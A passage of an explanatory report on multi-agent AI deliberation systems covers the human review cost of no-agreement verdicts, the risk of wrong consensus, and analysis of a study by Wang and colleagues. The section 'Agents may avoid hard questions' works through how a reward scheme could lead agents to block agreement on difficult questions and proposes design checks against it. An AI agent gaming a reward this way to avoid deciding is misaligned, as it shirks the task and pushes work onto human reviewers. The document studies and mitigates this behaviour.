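A small referral rate can still produce a large number of cases. At 3.5%, a service that handles a million cases a day would refer 35,000. At five minutes each, reviewing a day's referrals would take about 2,900 hours, or 365 eight-hour shifts. The four-state scheme would have sent 76 of its 600 test items (nearly 13%) straight to a person and another 382 back for more context. Some of those 382 would probably have needed a person later.

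According to the NIJ Journal's *Why Do Juries Hang?*, a retrial after a hung jury costs money and takes an emotional toll on victims and witnesses. Courts accept this for a few thousand serious cases, but the designer of an AI deliberation system may not be able to accept similar burdens for millions of minor ones.

When reviewers are scarce, the system should send them the cases where a mistake would do the most harm and the leading answer is least reliable, rather than just the oldest cases. For low-risk cases, it can act on the leading answer and record the dissent. A complete verdict saves reviewers time because they can go straight to the disputed point. However, reviewers in a hurry may just adopt the majority's answer, in which case the referral takes extra time and effort without adding any independent judgment. Hiding the vote count until the reviewer has decided would make that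 harder to do.

### Agents may avoid hard questions

If disagreement costs the agents nothing, they may learn to disagree whenever a question is difficult. Suppose a training scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, takes 1 away for a wrong one and gives *r* points for a no-agreement verdict. An agent that thinks the group has a probability *p* of being right expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

from an agreed answer. With *r* = 0, it does better by blocking agreement whenever *p* is below 50%. With *r* = 0.5, it should do so below 75%, and many answerable questions would end in a verdict. The designer can choose *r* so that the agents prefer a verdict only when referring the case would be worthwhile.

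The problem is milder in systems that do not train their agents, but an agent can still choose "no agreement" to avoid deciding if the prompt offers it as an answer. The system should therefore compute the verdict from the agents' positions instead of letting an agent select it. In the relevance study, each agent had to choose "relevant" or "irrelevant" in every round, and a case went to a person only if the two choices still differed. The designer can also check a sample of no-agreement verdicts against known answers. If the leading position is almost always right, the agents are disagreeing too readily.

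### Wrong consensus passes without a verdict

A no-agreement verdict cannot flag cases where the agents agree on a wrong answer. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agents were still split on 138 of 4,158 questions after the last round, and had agreed on a wrong answer to 586. The table compares these two groups of questions by field. The leading answer is the one to which the agents together gave the highest probability, and the number of wrong leading answers is calculated from the published accuracies.

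| Field | Still split | Split with a wrong leading answer | Wrong consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 27 | 15 | 83 |
| Law | 45 | 25 | 162 |
| Chemistry | 9 | 9 | 63 |
| Physics | 22 | 10 | 58 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 4 | 35 |
| Economics | 10 | 6 | 50 |
| Health | 7 | 3 | 67 |
| Psychology | 8 | 5 | 68 |
| All | 138 | 77 | 586 |

Split cases are good candidates for referral because the leading answer was wrong in 56% of them, compared with 14.6% of unanimous cases. But referring every split case would catch only 77 of 663 errors, or 12%. Accuracy on the questions the system still answered would rise from 84.1% to 85.4%.

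The same paper also reports lower consensus rates, which seem to contradict the count of 138 but almost certainly leave out agreements that the agents first reached in round 3. In engineering, for example, it reports consensus on 90.1% of questions, whereas the figures above imply 94.4%. Across all fields, the lower rates would leave about 247 questions without agreement. The paper describes these rates as agreement by the final round, but they nearly match the share of questions that stopped in rounds 0 to 2. If they do leave out round 3, both counts are right.

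The last round reduced the number of questions without agreement by roughly 109, from 247 to 138, while the number of initially disputed questions that had ended in wrong consensus rose from 414 to 469. About half of the agreements gained in that round were therefore on wrong answers. The estimate is rough, because agents can agree in one round and split again in the next. Even so, another round can remove the no-agreement warning without correcting the error behind it. The 138 remaining cases would also need the label "limit reached", since the agents had only three exchanges and some would probably have agreed in a fourth.

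The relevance study had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its accuracy figures imply that both agents agreed on a wrong label for about 40 of the 700 passages, while the system referred only about 24.

A system can recover part of the lost warning by including the record of first answers and later changes even when the agents agree. That would not help in the 117 cases where Wang and colleagues' agents all gave the same wrong answer from the start.
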